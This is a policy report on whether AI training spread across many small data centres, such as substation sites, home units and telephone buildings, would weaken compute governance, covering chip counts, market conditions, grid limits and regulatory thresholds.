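# Training AI on Many Small Data Centres, and What It Means for Compute Governance

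## What does compute governance rely on, and what is a small site?

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware that runs it. "Compute" means computing power, which in practice comes from specialised AI chips and the data centres that house them. A government might use compute governance to find out who is building the most capable AI models, or to influence how they do it. Many policy proposals start from chips because they are physical objects that very few companies can make, which makes them easier to track than code, data or researchers. Most of these proposals assume that developers train the most capable models in a few very large data centres. That assumption would no longer hold if a developer trained such a model on many small sites joined by ordinary network links.

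### Training, inference and clusters

A developer trains a model by running large amounts of text and other data through a network of numbers, called parameters, and correcting them after each batch. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or FLOP, that this takes. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010.

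Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run one copy. Serving millions of users takes many more. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research, including training, in 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. Compute governance still concentrates on training because nobody can do it with a handful of chips. Barnett notes that the files of the leading open models come to about a terabyte, and copies spread easily. Once a dangerous model exists, a regulator would have to watch even small groups of chips.

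Chips that train one model normally sit together because they have to keep its parameters synchronised. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch. All the groups then exchange the parameter changes they have calculated before any of them starts the next batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long this would take over a home internet connection for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of words) in batches of 63 million, or about 235,000 updates. With 32 bits for each parameter and an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, a single exchange would take about eight days and the whole run some 5,000 years.

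Developers therefore put the chips in one place and connect them with specialised networking. A set of chips joined this way is called a cluster. Small sites are being discussed because newer training methods need far less traffic between chips.

AI chips differ in speed, so researchers convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision and twice that at 8-bit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak 8-bit rate by the H100's, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The peak rates come from data sheets, and real performance can differ a good deal. Still, the unit allows a fair comparison between sites that use different chips.

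### Four properties of compute

The case that governments can regulate compute usually starts with Sastry, Heim and colleagues' *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They compare compute with the other inputs to an AI model (data, algorithms and skilled people) and find that it has four properties the others lack or have to a lesser degree.

Compute is detectable because a large training cluster fills an industrial building the size of several football fields and needs permits, cooling and a lot of electricity. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s that draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

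Compute is also excludable: whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. A chip busy with one job cannot do another at once. Algorithms are different because nobody can withdraw one after it has been published. In the 1970s, for example, the American government failed to restrict RSA, an encryption method.

Quantifiability is the simplest of the four. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory, but no one has a good measure of a laboratory's talent.

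Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips when the paper came out.

Only detectability depends directly on the size of the site. Chips in a small building come from the same factories as chips on a giant campus, and an inspector who knows about them can count them just as well. Sastry and colleagues warned in a footnote that detectability might suffer if training across many data centres became viable. They also acknowledge that finding a data centre isn't enough to show which models its chips are training or running. To learn that, a regulator needs reports from the owner.

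### Where the chips are

Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres, compiled from satellite images, permits and company statements. In late November 2026 it covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, which is the power capacity for computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. The largest site was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,246 megawatts and about 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Stargate Abilene, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, had about 1.02 million. Amazon's New Carlisle campus for Anthropic, Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta each had around 800,000. The largest site in March 2025 was the first Colossus, which had 200,000 chips and 300 megawatts according to Pilz and colleagues. The record for computing capacity has therefore grown about sevenfold in twenty months.

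Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the sites in its database hold 46% of all deployed AI compute as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The remainder includes small sites, but also most facilities that opened before 2024 and some large ones that Epoch AI has yet to find. The database's usual cut-off is about 100 megawatts of IT power at full size, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which adds that smaller sites are harder to find and could together use a significant amount of power. The share of compute in small sites is therefore unknown, and could be substantial.

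Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from November 2025, covered 13 American data centres with about 15% of the world's compute. Much of the rise in that share since then must come from adding sites to the list, so the figures also don't show that compute is moving into large sites.

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its location, and is becoming more so. By Epoch AI's count, the five largest hyperscalers (large cloud and internet companies), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that the five AI developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of what was running. Other organisations therefore use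 much of the compute, although a good deal of it is in the five hyperscalers' buildings.

### Two kinds of threshold

Rules based on compute need a line above which they apply, and there are two quite different places to draw it.

A training threshold applies once the total FLOP used to train a model, over weeks or months, passes some limit, wherever the chips were. A cluster threshold applies once the computing capacity of a single cluster or facility passes some limit, whatever its owner does with it. If a developer trains one model on ten sites, each a little under the cluster limit, and the total passes the training limit, only the training threshold applies. A giant campus that only serves chatbot users would meet the cluster threshold but not the training threshold.

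Thresholds on training compute and on cluster size can work together. Sastry and colleagues point out that anyone who knows a cluster's specifications can work out whether it could train a model of a given size. Barnett describes a strict international regime that relies on this connection. States would prohibit training above a set amount of compute. To enforce this, they would move every cluster above a certain size into data centres monitored by inspectors.

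A developer can make a training threshold harder to enforce by splitting a run among several cloud providers, so that no single provider sees the whole run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls this compute structuring. The run still exceeds the threshold, but detecting that requires someone to add up the compute used across all the providers.

The definition of "cluster" also matters. Sastry and colleagues use the word for any compute that works as a single system, even when the parts are far apart. Most people use it for chips in one place, as does the definition above. Twenty linked sites would count as one large cluster under the broad meaning, but as twenty small ones under the narrow meaning.

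### Three ways to scatter a training run

Writers on this subject often run together three arrangements that have little in common beyond some of the mathematics.

Large companies link their own giant campuses mainly because of electricity. It is hard to get one gigawatt at each of ten sites, but even harder to get ten gigawatts at one. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, and Google trained Gemini 1.5, across more than one data centre, though neither company has said how far apart the buildings were. These companies can pay for dedicated fibre between campuses. This changes little for a regulator, because each campus is easy to spot on its own.

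At the other extreme, volunteers and small firms who don't know each other pool whatever chips they have over the internet. Software handles slow connections, mismatched machines and participants who drop out. A start-up called Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, using about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs of this kind used roughly a thousandth as much compute as the biggest models of the time. Some of the people building these networks want them to work without a central coordinator, which would leave a regulator with no obvious party to contact.

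A fleet falls between these. It is a set of many small sites that one operator or buyer uses as a single pool of compute. Someone is in charge, as at a large company, and the hardware is data-centre chips rather than gaming cards in people's homes. But each site is too small to attract much notice, and the links between sites may be ordinary. The rest of this report is mainly about fleets.

Existing terms don't fit a fleet well. Kryś and colleagues propose "distributed" for training across distant sites under one coordinator, and "decentralised" for training on a community's hardware with no coordinator. By that test a fleet does distributed training, which puts it in the same category as Google. Epoch AI instead groups "thousands of small datacenters" with individual consumers who pool spare machines. Evidence about Google or about pooled consumer machines may therefore not apply directly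 to a fleet.

### How small is small?

A small site, for present purposes, draws up to about 20 megawatts. To turn megawatts into chips, divide the power of the site by the power each chip needs once everything around it is included:

chips = site power ÷ (rated chip power × server overhead × building overhead)

An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives the rule of thumb that a whole data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, or about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including the building and cooling. A 5-megawatt site can therefore power roughly 3,500 H100s.

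That figure is slightly high. Pilz and colleagues multiply a chip's power by 2.03 for the servers and 1.10 for the building, which gives 1.56 kilowatts per chip and about 3,200 chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a more detailed estimate of 1.453 kilowatts per chip before cooling. By that estimate, if "5 megawatts" refers to IT power, as it more often does in the industry, the site can power 3,440 chips and the rule of thumb is about right. If it refers to everything the site takes from the grid, cooling adds 20% to 40% to the power per chip, and the number falls to between 2,500 and 2,900.

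Newer chips, however, do more computing per watt. By Epoch AI's figures, a processor from Nvidia's later GB200 generation needs 2,090 watts before cooling and does the work of 2.53 H100s, so the same 5 megawatts of IT power can run the equivalent of about 6,000 H100s.

| Site | Power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small site with H100s | 5 MW | about 3,500 |
| Small site with GB200s | 5 MW (IT) | about 6,000 |
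| Small site at the upper limit, with GB200s | 20 MW (IT) | about 24,000 |
| First Colossus, March 2025 | 300 MW | about 200,000 |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1,246 MW (IT) | about 1,475,000 |

A 5-megawatt site is tiny by the standards of a large cloud company. It would take more than 400 such sites, filled with H100s, to match Colossus 2, and about 500 to match the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

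A small site is powerful by older standards. The leading AI supercomputer of 2019 was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Pilz and colleagues found that the first Colossus, with its 200,000 chips, had over 50 times Summit's performance. Summit was therefore equivalent to somewhat fewer than 4,000 H100s, or about one 5-megawatt site. A 20-megawatt site with current chips has more compute than the 20,000-chip Amazon cluster that was used in 2024 as an example of a cluster too big to go unnoticed.

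## Why would the largest developers leave small sites to others?

The largest AI developers have little reason to rent a 5-megawatt site. Burch and Margulies (2026) argue in *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won't Survive The AI Boom* that this leaves an opening for newcomers, who can gather small pockets of capacity that bigger companies pass over. Both have an interest in the subject, since Burch works for Contrary, the investment firm that published the report, and Margulies runs American Compute. But the report is pessimistic about the newcomers' prospects, so it's hard to read as a sales pitch.

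### Costs that come with every site

Some of the costs of a data centre, such as chips and electricity, grow with its size. But every site, however small, also brings the costs of negotiating a lease and a power contract, connecting the building to the grid and a fibre line, and guarding it. Small sites can also face some of the same requirements as large ones. According to Lorica (2026), in *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers*, half of 55 American utility pricing plans treat a customer as large at 25 megawatts or less, and smaller sites may still need backup generators, air permits and noise controls.

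The table below shows what this means for a buyer who wants 1 gigawatt of IT power. It assumes GB200 chips and compares each site with the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

| Size of each site | Sites needed for 1 GW | H100-equivalents per site | Share of OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 MW | 500 | about 2,400 | 0.14% |
| 25 MW | 40 | about 30,000 | 1.7% |
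| 500 MW | 2 | about 600,000 | 35% |

With one contract per site, the buyer signs 500 contracts in the first case and two in the last. Staff costs also grow with the number of sites. Keeping one guard and one technician on site at all hours takes eight or nine full-time people, since a week has 168 hours. For 500 sites, that comes to about 4,200 people. Two large campuses would each need many more than eight or nine, but far fewer than 4,200 in total.

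These costs are modest, however, compared with current rents. If each of those people costs $120,000 a year, the two posts cost about $1 million. A 2-megawatt site can hold roughly 1,400 H100s. These rented for $2.95 an hour each in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), so renting them all out for a year would bring in about $36 million. Overheads of a million or two would reduce the profit but wouldn't make the site worthless.

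Lack of time probably limits large developers more than the cost of guards does. Burch and Margulies think AI companies care about the volume of compute they can secure as much as its price, and that the leading laboratories have no interest in combining hundreds of small deployments. The lawyers and engineers who arrange a 2-megawatt deal could instead work on one that would increase the company's compute by a third.

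*The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, describes the same preference. SemiAnalysis is a semiconductor research firm that surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of compute and arranges some deals itself. It reports that AI laboratories dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, where they take blocks of 50 or 100 megawatts or more. Fifty megawatts can power about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At that size a laboratory can also influence the cluster's design, including its storage and networking. Sellers like these contracts because a few large deals bring in as much revenue as dozens of small ones and take less work to sell.

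### How lenders sort the market

Many of those sellers are neoclouds, cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. They buy the chips largely with borrowed money, so lenders have a good deal of influence over who gets to build.

Lenders don't much like AI chips as collateral because the chips lose value quickly. According to Burch and Margulies, they want a signed contract in which a customer promises to pay for the compute even if it goes unused. The neocloud typically puts the chips and the contract into a separate company, and if the neocloud defaults, the lenders take over that company and collect the customer's payments. The loan's safety therefore depends mostly on the customer. The industry calls this "look-through credit", since the lender looks through the neocloud to the customer. A $100 million equipment loan goes through easily if the customer is a Fortune 500 company but stalls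 if the customer is a new start-up.

Contract length matters too. Burch and Margulies find that few of the buyers who deal with newcomers will commit for more than 12 months. With a one-year contract, a lender who expects repayment over five years is exposed to changes in chip rental prices in years two to five.

Newcomers that do get a loan pay 11% or more in interest, compared with 9% for established neoclouds. On $100 million repaid in equal annual instalments over five years, an 11% rate means paying $27.1 million a year, only about 5% more than the $25.7 million due at 9%. Getting a loan at all is harder, because many customers won't sign until they have seen the chips running in a building, but the newcomer can't buy the chips without a loan, and the lender won't lend without a signed customer.

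As a result, large buyers rent from large sellers. SemiAnalysis describes deals in which a big cloud company signs a contract for a neocloud's compute and passes the compute on to an AI laboratory. The neocloud can then borrow on the cloud company's credit rating. SpaceX, the rocket company that now also owns the Colossus data centres, makes more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). Smaller customers with weaker credit go to smaller sellers and pay more.

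### The capacity that is left over

Writers on the market point to several kinds of capacity that this sorting leaves behind.

Spare power at industrial plants is the clearest example. A factory or power station may have a grid connection or generator that it doesn't fully use. Burch and Margulies describe a waste-to-energy plant with a steady 2 megawatts to spare, which is too little to interest Microsoft, but a small company could use it almost at once. That speed matters a lot because North American utilities were quoting waits of four to seven years for new grid connections. *Exploring Alternatives to Hyperscale at the USEA Energy Tech Forum* (2025), from the electricity-market trade publication RTO Insider, describes companies already using stranded and underused energy projects to power smaller Bitcoin and AI facilities.

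However, spare power is not always available when a data centre needs it. Lorica cites a model of a 25-megawatt site near Houston in which the grid had spare capacity at night but almost none on summer afternoons.

Large developers want some former cryptocurrency mines, which come with power contracts, cooling and industrial buildings. Latitude Media visited a campus on Lake Ontario owned by TeraWulf, which began in cryptocurrency mining. The company plans to expand the site to 750 megawatts and has signed a ten-year, $3.7 billion hosting deal there with Google's backing. Large developers may well pass over mines of a few megawatts because they are small. Some owners of these mines also lack the skills to run a modern liquid-cooled data centre, and an industry adviser told Latitude Media that many former miners don't understand how hard it is.

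The other two possible reasons are older chips and short leases. We might expect a developer that wants the newest hardware for five years to ignore a few thousand H100s that are available for the next ten months.

### Does anyone else want it?

Rent for older chips rose even after better ones arrived, which suggests that people still want them. Before late 2025, most of the industry expected it to fall, according to SemiAnalysis. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, put the H100 at $3.28 an hour in early September, up 22% in a month, as companies that couldn't get enough of the newer chips turned to old ones. Rent figures need some care because they measure different things. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the average H100 deal with a neocloud and the typical advertised price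 were almost 80 cents apart.

| Date | H100 rent per hour | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| June 2026 | about $2.00 | General market rate | Burch and Margulies |
| September 2026 | $3.28 | Hourly cloud rental | 정 |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Index of neocloud transactions | EconoTimes |
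| October 2026 | $3.53 | Median of 36 advertised prices | EconoTimes |
| November 2026 | $2.95 | Implied rental price | EconoTimes |

The rows don't form a single series, so the dips between them may mean little. But every 2026 figure is above the October 2025 low, even though the chip went on sale in 2022.

The H100 is still cheap for the arithmetic it does. In late November the newer B200 rented for $9.52 an hour. If a B200 does the work of about two and a half H100s, as the closely related GB200 processor does, its price is roughly $3.80 per H100-equivalent, and the H100 costs over a fifth less than that. The H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory, cost $6.88 an hour. Renters evidently pay for memory as well as FLOP, so those who can manage with less memory can get the same arithmetic for less money.

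A site that is short of power still has good reason to get rid of its H100s. At those prices, five megawatts of H100s would earn about $10,000 an hour. The same power would earn about $23,000 with B200s, if they draw as much as GB200 processors do. Old chips might therefore move from large campuses to smaller sites over time.

By the middle of 2026 this had not happened. Burch and Margulies report that operators, including Meta, were keeping their used chips, and that the firms that normally resell or recycle them had stopped receiving any. A new B300 was easier to buy than a used H100. SemiAnalysis found that AI laboratories were renewing the leases on their existing H100s and H200s, which kept those chips off the market. Some H100 contracts now run to 2028.

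Short leases were in demand too. SemiAnalysis found that laboratories were adding shorter contracts to their long ones. When it looked for just 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had nothing left. Some tenants had divided up their clusters and were subletting the parts. Rented data-centre space was just as scarce, and Burch and Margulies describe almost every rental facility in the United States and Canada as fully booked.

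The claim that nobody bids for this capacity is too strong for older chips and short leases, which even the largest laboratories were buying in 2026. It is better supported for sites with only a few megawatts of available power. The evidence for that comes mostly from people who want to build on such sites, but it fits with what SemiAnalysis says about the size of the blocks that laboratories sign for. Even at these sites, the largest buyers have passed over only a grid connection. Somebody still has to put up a building and buy the chips, and plenty of smaller customers want the chips once they are running. According to Burch and Margulies, most start-ups that had raised a second large round of funding were looking for 2 megawatts or more in June 2026. Anyone planning to train a model across many small sites has to outbid these smaller customers.

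### Are small clusters cheaper?

The market loosened towards the end of 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports SemiAnalysis data in which contract prices for B300 and GB300 chips fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most types of contract. SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to new supply rather than weaker demand. Nvidia and its partners are bringing more than 600 megawatts online, most of it for leases of one to three years, and SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts for the short-term market. About 300 megawatts more needs new tenants because customers abroad lost access under new American export rules.

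EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) reports Musk as saying that rents are falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips that don't need high-speed networking, and rising sharply for large clusters with fast links. Five thousand GB300s draw about 10 megawatts, so many small sites would fall below that size. This is the most direct evidence that small, loosely connected clusters are losing value, but Musk has large, tightly connected clusters to rent out.

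A discount is harder to find in SpaceX's own prices. *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that the company cut its quotes for small clusters of Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, level with its price for large clusters. Small customers had been paying about a third more per chip, as buyers of small amounts usually do. The cut removed that premium but did not make small clusters cheaper than large ones.

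How the chips inside a site are connected may also matter more than how many there are. Gavin Baker, an early Nvidia investor, says in the same EconoTimes article that companies can't find enough systems of 1,024 chips or more, even when they offer more than November's prices. A 1,024-chip system of GB300s needs only about 2 megawatts, so a small site with fast internal networking could supply one of these scarce systems. None of these reports compares large and small clusters with the same chips, networking and lease length, so the size of any discount for small clusters is unknown.

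### Could the large buyers come back?

Some of the largest developers may already be using small sites indirectly. Burch and Margulies report that bigger neoclouds buy compute from newcomers and resell it under their own name. This spares the buyer much of the trouble of using small sites, since one contract with the neocloud can replace dozens. Burch and Margulies doubt that this arrangement will last, because a large neocloud has little reason to share its margin once it can build enough clusters of its own.

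Developers also look for outside compute for inference, which is much easier to spread over separate sites than training. Musk has publicly asked for outside compute to run SpaceX's Grok model, so that SpaceX can use the part of Colossus 2 it hasn't rented out solely for training. 华尔街见闻 reports that he will only consider GB300s that are already switched on, from suppliers with strong software support and physical security, so a converted mine with older chips would not qualify.

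Software that can train one model across several sites would give large developers less reason to ignore small ones. Lorica notes that the company Core Automation has already trained a mid-sized model across clusters in the United States and Asia. Large developers are working on this too. *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) describes Google's research on training models with idle chips in its own data centres around the world, over standard network connections. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a 10-gigawatt training run that would draw power from many locations.

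Better software would not reduce the number of leases to sign or buildings to guard, so a developer that had it would probably start with its own idle chips, as Google is doing, then look for sites of tens or hundreds of megawatts, and turn to two-megawatt sites last. Burch and Margulies estimate that the newcomers have three to five years before large new campuses open and undercut them.

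## What fleets of small sites are being built, and what limits them?

Large buyers tend to pass over sites of a few megawatts because each one takes so much work to arrange. During 2026 several companies proposed running many such sites as one pool. Most of these fleets were still plans or prototypes in early December 2026, and their builders want them mainly for inference. The local grid limits how large they can grow, and it often has less spare capacity than the companies' round numbers imply.

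### Data centres beside substations

A substation lowers the voltage of power from high-voltage transmission lines for the homes and businesses around it. Many substations have some unused capacity. On 3 February 2026, according to the American Public Power Association, the non-profit research organisation EPRI announced a project to put small data centres next to substations. EPRI is working with Nvidia, the property company Prologis and the data-centre builder InfraPartners to study sites of 5 to 20 megawatts for "distributed inference", which means answering requests close to the hospitals, banks, warehouses and public offices that send them.

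Climateer Invest's *Your Next AI Query May Travel Where the Power Is* (2026), a partial reprint of an article from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes the plan as it stood in May. The partners would build about 25 sites across five American utilities later that year and operate them together. If one substation had too much demand or lost power, computing work would move to a site whose substation had spare capacity. Ben Sooter, who leads EPRI's work on distributed AI, said a single site of this size is too small for most data centre operators, but several become useful when they run as one.

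This is the closest thing to a fleet that anyone has announced. Twenty-five sites would together draw 125 to 500 megawatts from the grid. If they used GB200 chips and had typical cooling overhead, they would have between 110,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. Even the upper figure is about a third of Colossus 2's computing power.

The project may be behind schedule. The original target was at least five pilot sites by the end of 2026, according to Edge Infrastructure Review's *AI inference moves closer to the grid*. With less than a month to go, there were no reports that any had opened.

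### Units on the sides of houses

Span, a San Francisco company that makes electrical panels for managing a home's power use, wants to build on a far smaller scale. In April it launched XFRA, a cabinet about the size of an air-conditioning unit that stands outside a house and runs AI chips on power the household isn't using. Each unit contains 16 of Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 chips, according to The Dallas Express. Span names Nvidia as a launch partner and expects to sell the computing power to large cloud companies and AI cloud providers (SPAN, 2026). Homeowners who host a unit would get a backup battery and cheaper electricity and internet, though Span says in *What is XFRA* that the details are still in development.

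Duprey (2026) reports in *Nvidia Wants Your Next House to be a Mini Data Center* that Span claims it could install 8,000 units six times faster than a comparable 100-megawatt data centre could be built, and at a fifth of the cost. That is 12.5 kilowatts per unit. The cost claim probably excludes the chips, which cost about the same wherever they are. If so, the saving on the whole project would be much smaller.

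Fortune reports that Span has installed XFRA prototypes in Northern California and that PulteGroup, one of the largest American homebuilders, is testing the units. Ars Technica's *The newest AI boom pitch* (2026) describes a 100-home trial planned for that year. At 12.5 kilowatts per home, the trial would draw 1.25 megawatts, which fits Span's forecast of one to two megawatts in 2026.

Span forecasts installing more than 1 gigawatt a year from 2027. That would take 80,000 new units a year, or about 220 a day, while its current trial has 100 in total. The neighbourhood grid could also be a problem. An American home uses a little over 1 kilowatt on average, so one unit running at full power draws about as much as ten homes. A house's own connection may be able to carry that, but the house shares a transformer with its neighbours. If many of them had units too, Span's panels would have to reduce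 some units' power when the transformer neared its limit.

### Telephone buildings and old mines

Telephone companies own another stock of small sites. BeBeez describes thousands of American telephone exchanges, built between the 1950s and about the 1990s, that have emptied as carriers replace copper lines with fibre. Nvidia has reportedly held talks about using more than 130 old telephone buildings, but no agreement has been reported.

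Nvidia says that the spare power at the world's roughly 100,000 telecoms sites could support more than 100 gigawatts of AI capacity over time, or about 1 megawatt per site. In *Spectrum Deploys AI Infrastructure at the Network Edge Using NVIDIA AI Grid* (March 2026), the American cable company Charter says that it has over 1,000 such sites with hundreds of megawatts between them, and that it is installing the same RTX Pro 6000 chips that Span uses. The hundreds of megawatts are the total power at Charter's sites, not the amount that AI chips are using.

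SiliconANGLE reports that existing sites of this kind can't support the weight, cooling needs or power density of a modern AI rack, and describes "30 gigawatts stuck in 30-kilowatt racks". Nvidia sells the GB200 in racks of 72 processors, which together draw about 150 kilowatts before cooling, five times what a 30-kilowatt rack position can supply. Smaller chips like Charter's avoid the problem but provide less computing power per building. Telephone companies have tried turning exchanges into small data centres, but Data Center Dynamics reports that most of these experiments fell short of expectations.

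Former cryptocurrency mines are better prepared, since they already have high-capacity power connections. But the conversions that attract large tenants are large sites. At its full planned size, TeraWulf's campus on Lake Ontario would draw more than 37 times the maximum power for a small site. Mines of a few megawatts would suit a fleet better, but an operator would have to refit each one for modern chips.

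| Project | Planned size | Main purpose | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI, Nvidia, Prologis and InfraPartners | About 25 sites of 5–20 MW | Inference | Announced; no reported openings |
| Span's XFRA | About 12.5 kW per home; over 1 GW a year from 2027 | Computing for cloud companies | Prototypes installed; 100-home trial planned for 2026 |
| Charter's network sites | Over 1,000 sites with hundreds of MW in total | Applications that need quick responses | First chips announced in March |
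| Nvidia and old telephone buildings | More than 130 buildings | Not announced | Reported talks |
| TeraWulf, Lake Ontario | 750 MW on one campus | Hosting for AI tenants | Converted mine, expanding |

### Why the builders want inference

Inference divides easily because a site that holds a full copy of a model can answer each request independently of other sites. It only has to receive the question and send back the answer, and an answer of 1,000 tokens is about 4 kilobytes of text. By contrast, each site in a synchronised training run of DeepSeek-V3 would have to send about 2.7 terabytes after every batch, several hundred million times as much.

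The sites can also be small, since a few chips are enough to run one copy of a frontier model. An operator can serve more users by adding copies, which don't need to communicate with each other.

Inference also copes well with interruptions, which is important for the EPRI project. When a substation runs short of power, the operator can send the neighbouring site's requests elsewhere. Long conversations are a little harder to move because the chips store intermediate results for them, but another site can recompute these from the text. At worst, a user waits a few more seconds. In ordinary synchronised training, the other sites would have to wait for the missing one or carry on without its share of the work.

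Being close to users is a smaller advantage. Charter says its sites are less than 10 milliseconds from 500 million devices. That could help with live video or controlling machines, but someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot to write a page of text will hardly notice the difference.

An operator could still use the same chips for training. A fleet built for inference might have idle chips at night, when its users are asleep. But its builder would have had little reason to pay for fast links between sites, or for the largest tightly connected systems inside them. Training on such a fleet would require methods that tolerate slow connections and sites that sometimes drop out.

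### How much can substations spare?

EPRI studied how much unused power individual substations have. Sooter said about 5 MW is nominally available on average, with a maximum of 20 MW. Marc Spieler, who runs Nvidia's energy business, said the United States has 55,000 substations, and that 5, 10 or 20 MW to spare at each would add up quickly.

Sites at 55,000 substations would total 275 gigawatts at 5 megawatts each, or 1,100 gigawatts at 20 megawatts each. The higher total is more than twice the average output of all American power stations, which is about 500 gigawatts. Twenty megawatts was also the most that EPRI found at any substation, so they can't all have that much.

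The 275 gigawatts is also hard to believe, even if EPRI's average is right, because the spare capacity at one substation often depends on how much power nearby substations are using. Suppose ten substations get their power from one transmission line that can carry 20 megawatts more than it does now. Each substation could take a 5-megawatt data centre if no other did. Adding up their individual capacities would give 50 megawatts, but the line could supply only four of the ten sites.

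Small sites are also limited by how much electricity power stations can generate. A substation's transformer may have room to carry more electricity, but somebody still has to generate it. PJM (2026), the company that runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, expects to enter the year from June 2027 without enough generating capacity to meet its reliability standard, mainly because of the growth of data centres. A thousand 5-megawatt sites would add as much demand as five 1-gigawatt campuses, so spreading them out makes little difference when the whole region is short of generation.

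Utilities also keep some capacity spare so that one substation can take over when another fails. Some of the rest will go to new homes and electric cars. A data centre also needs land and a fibre connection, which not every substation has nearby.

Two local models show that the grid's ability to supply a small site depends on location and time. In a simulation of San Francisco's grid, 11 megawatts was enough to overload a transformer, although that is well within EPRI's range for a small site. At the modelled site near Houston, the difficult hours were summer afternoons. A utility therefore has to study each location for each hour of the year before it can promise a site power, and a national average doesn't help much with that.

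Sooter's partial answer to the Houston problem is to move work away from busy substations, which he says can double the power available to a fleet. Suppose a substation has 10 megawatts to spare for most of the year but only 5 on the hottest afternoons. A data centre that needs constant power can draw only 5 megawatts, while one that agrees to cut back on those afternoons can draw 10 the rest of the time.

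To use the extra power, the operator must either keep some chips in reserve or accept slower service for a few hours. This is because when a site cuts back, its chips stand idle and its requests need free chips at other sites. Spreading the sites over five utilities should help, as long as the same heatwave doesn't affect them all.

So the 5-megawatt average is a reasonable guide to the size of one site, but not to how many sites the country could have. EPRI's pilot needs only about 25 suitable substations out of 55,000, which should not be hard to find. A fleet of several gigawatts would need hundreds of sites and run into the shared limits much sooner.

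### When do several small sites count as one?

Small sites have one clear legal advantage: they are exempt from many rules for large electricity users. The size threshold varies, but in many of the utility pricing plans Lorica describes, it is low enough that a 20-megawatt site will sometimes face the same terms as a giant campus. A 5-megawatt site will face them less often.

Federal regulators have moved towards a higher threshold. In October 2025 the Department of Energy proposed standard rules for connecting facilities of 20 megawatts or more, according to the law firm White & Case. In June the federal energy regulator, FERC (2026), suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer that uses at least 50 megawatts at a single site and connects at more than 69 kilovolts. Every site in EPRI's range is below 50 megawatts, and many would probably also connect at 69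 kilovolts or below.

A per-site limit gives companies a reason to split a large project into small ones. PJM tried to prevent this in a plan it sent to FERC in August, which kept the 50-megawatt threshold but proposed treating all "affiliated load facilities within a one-mile radius" as one site. PJM had heard during consultations that what looks like several modest customers may be one company with several data centres close together. It took the one-mile distance from a federal rule on small power producers, under which facilities within a mile of each other always count as one.

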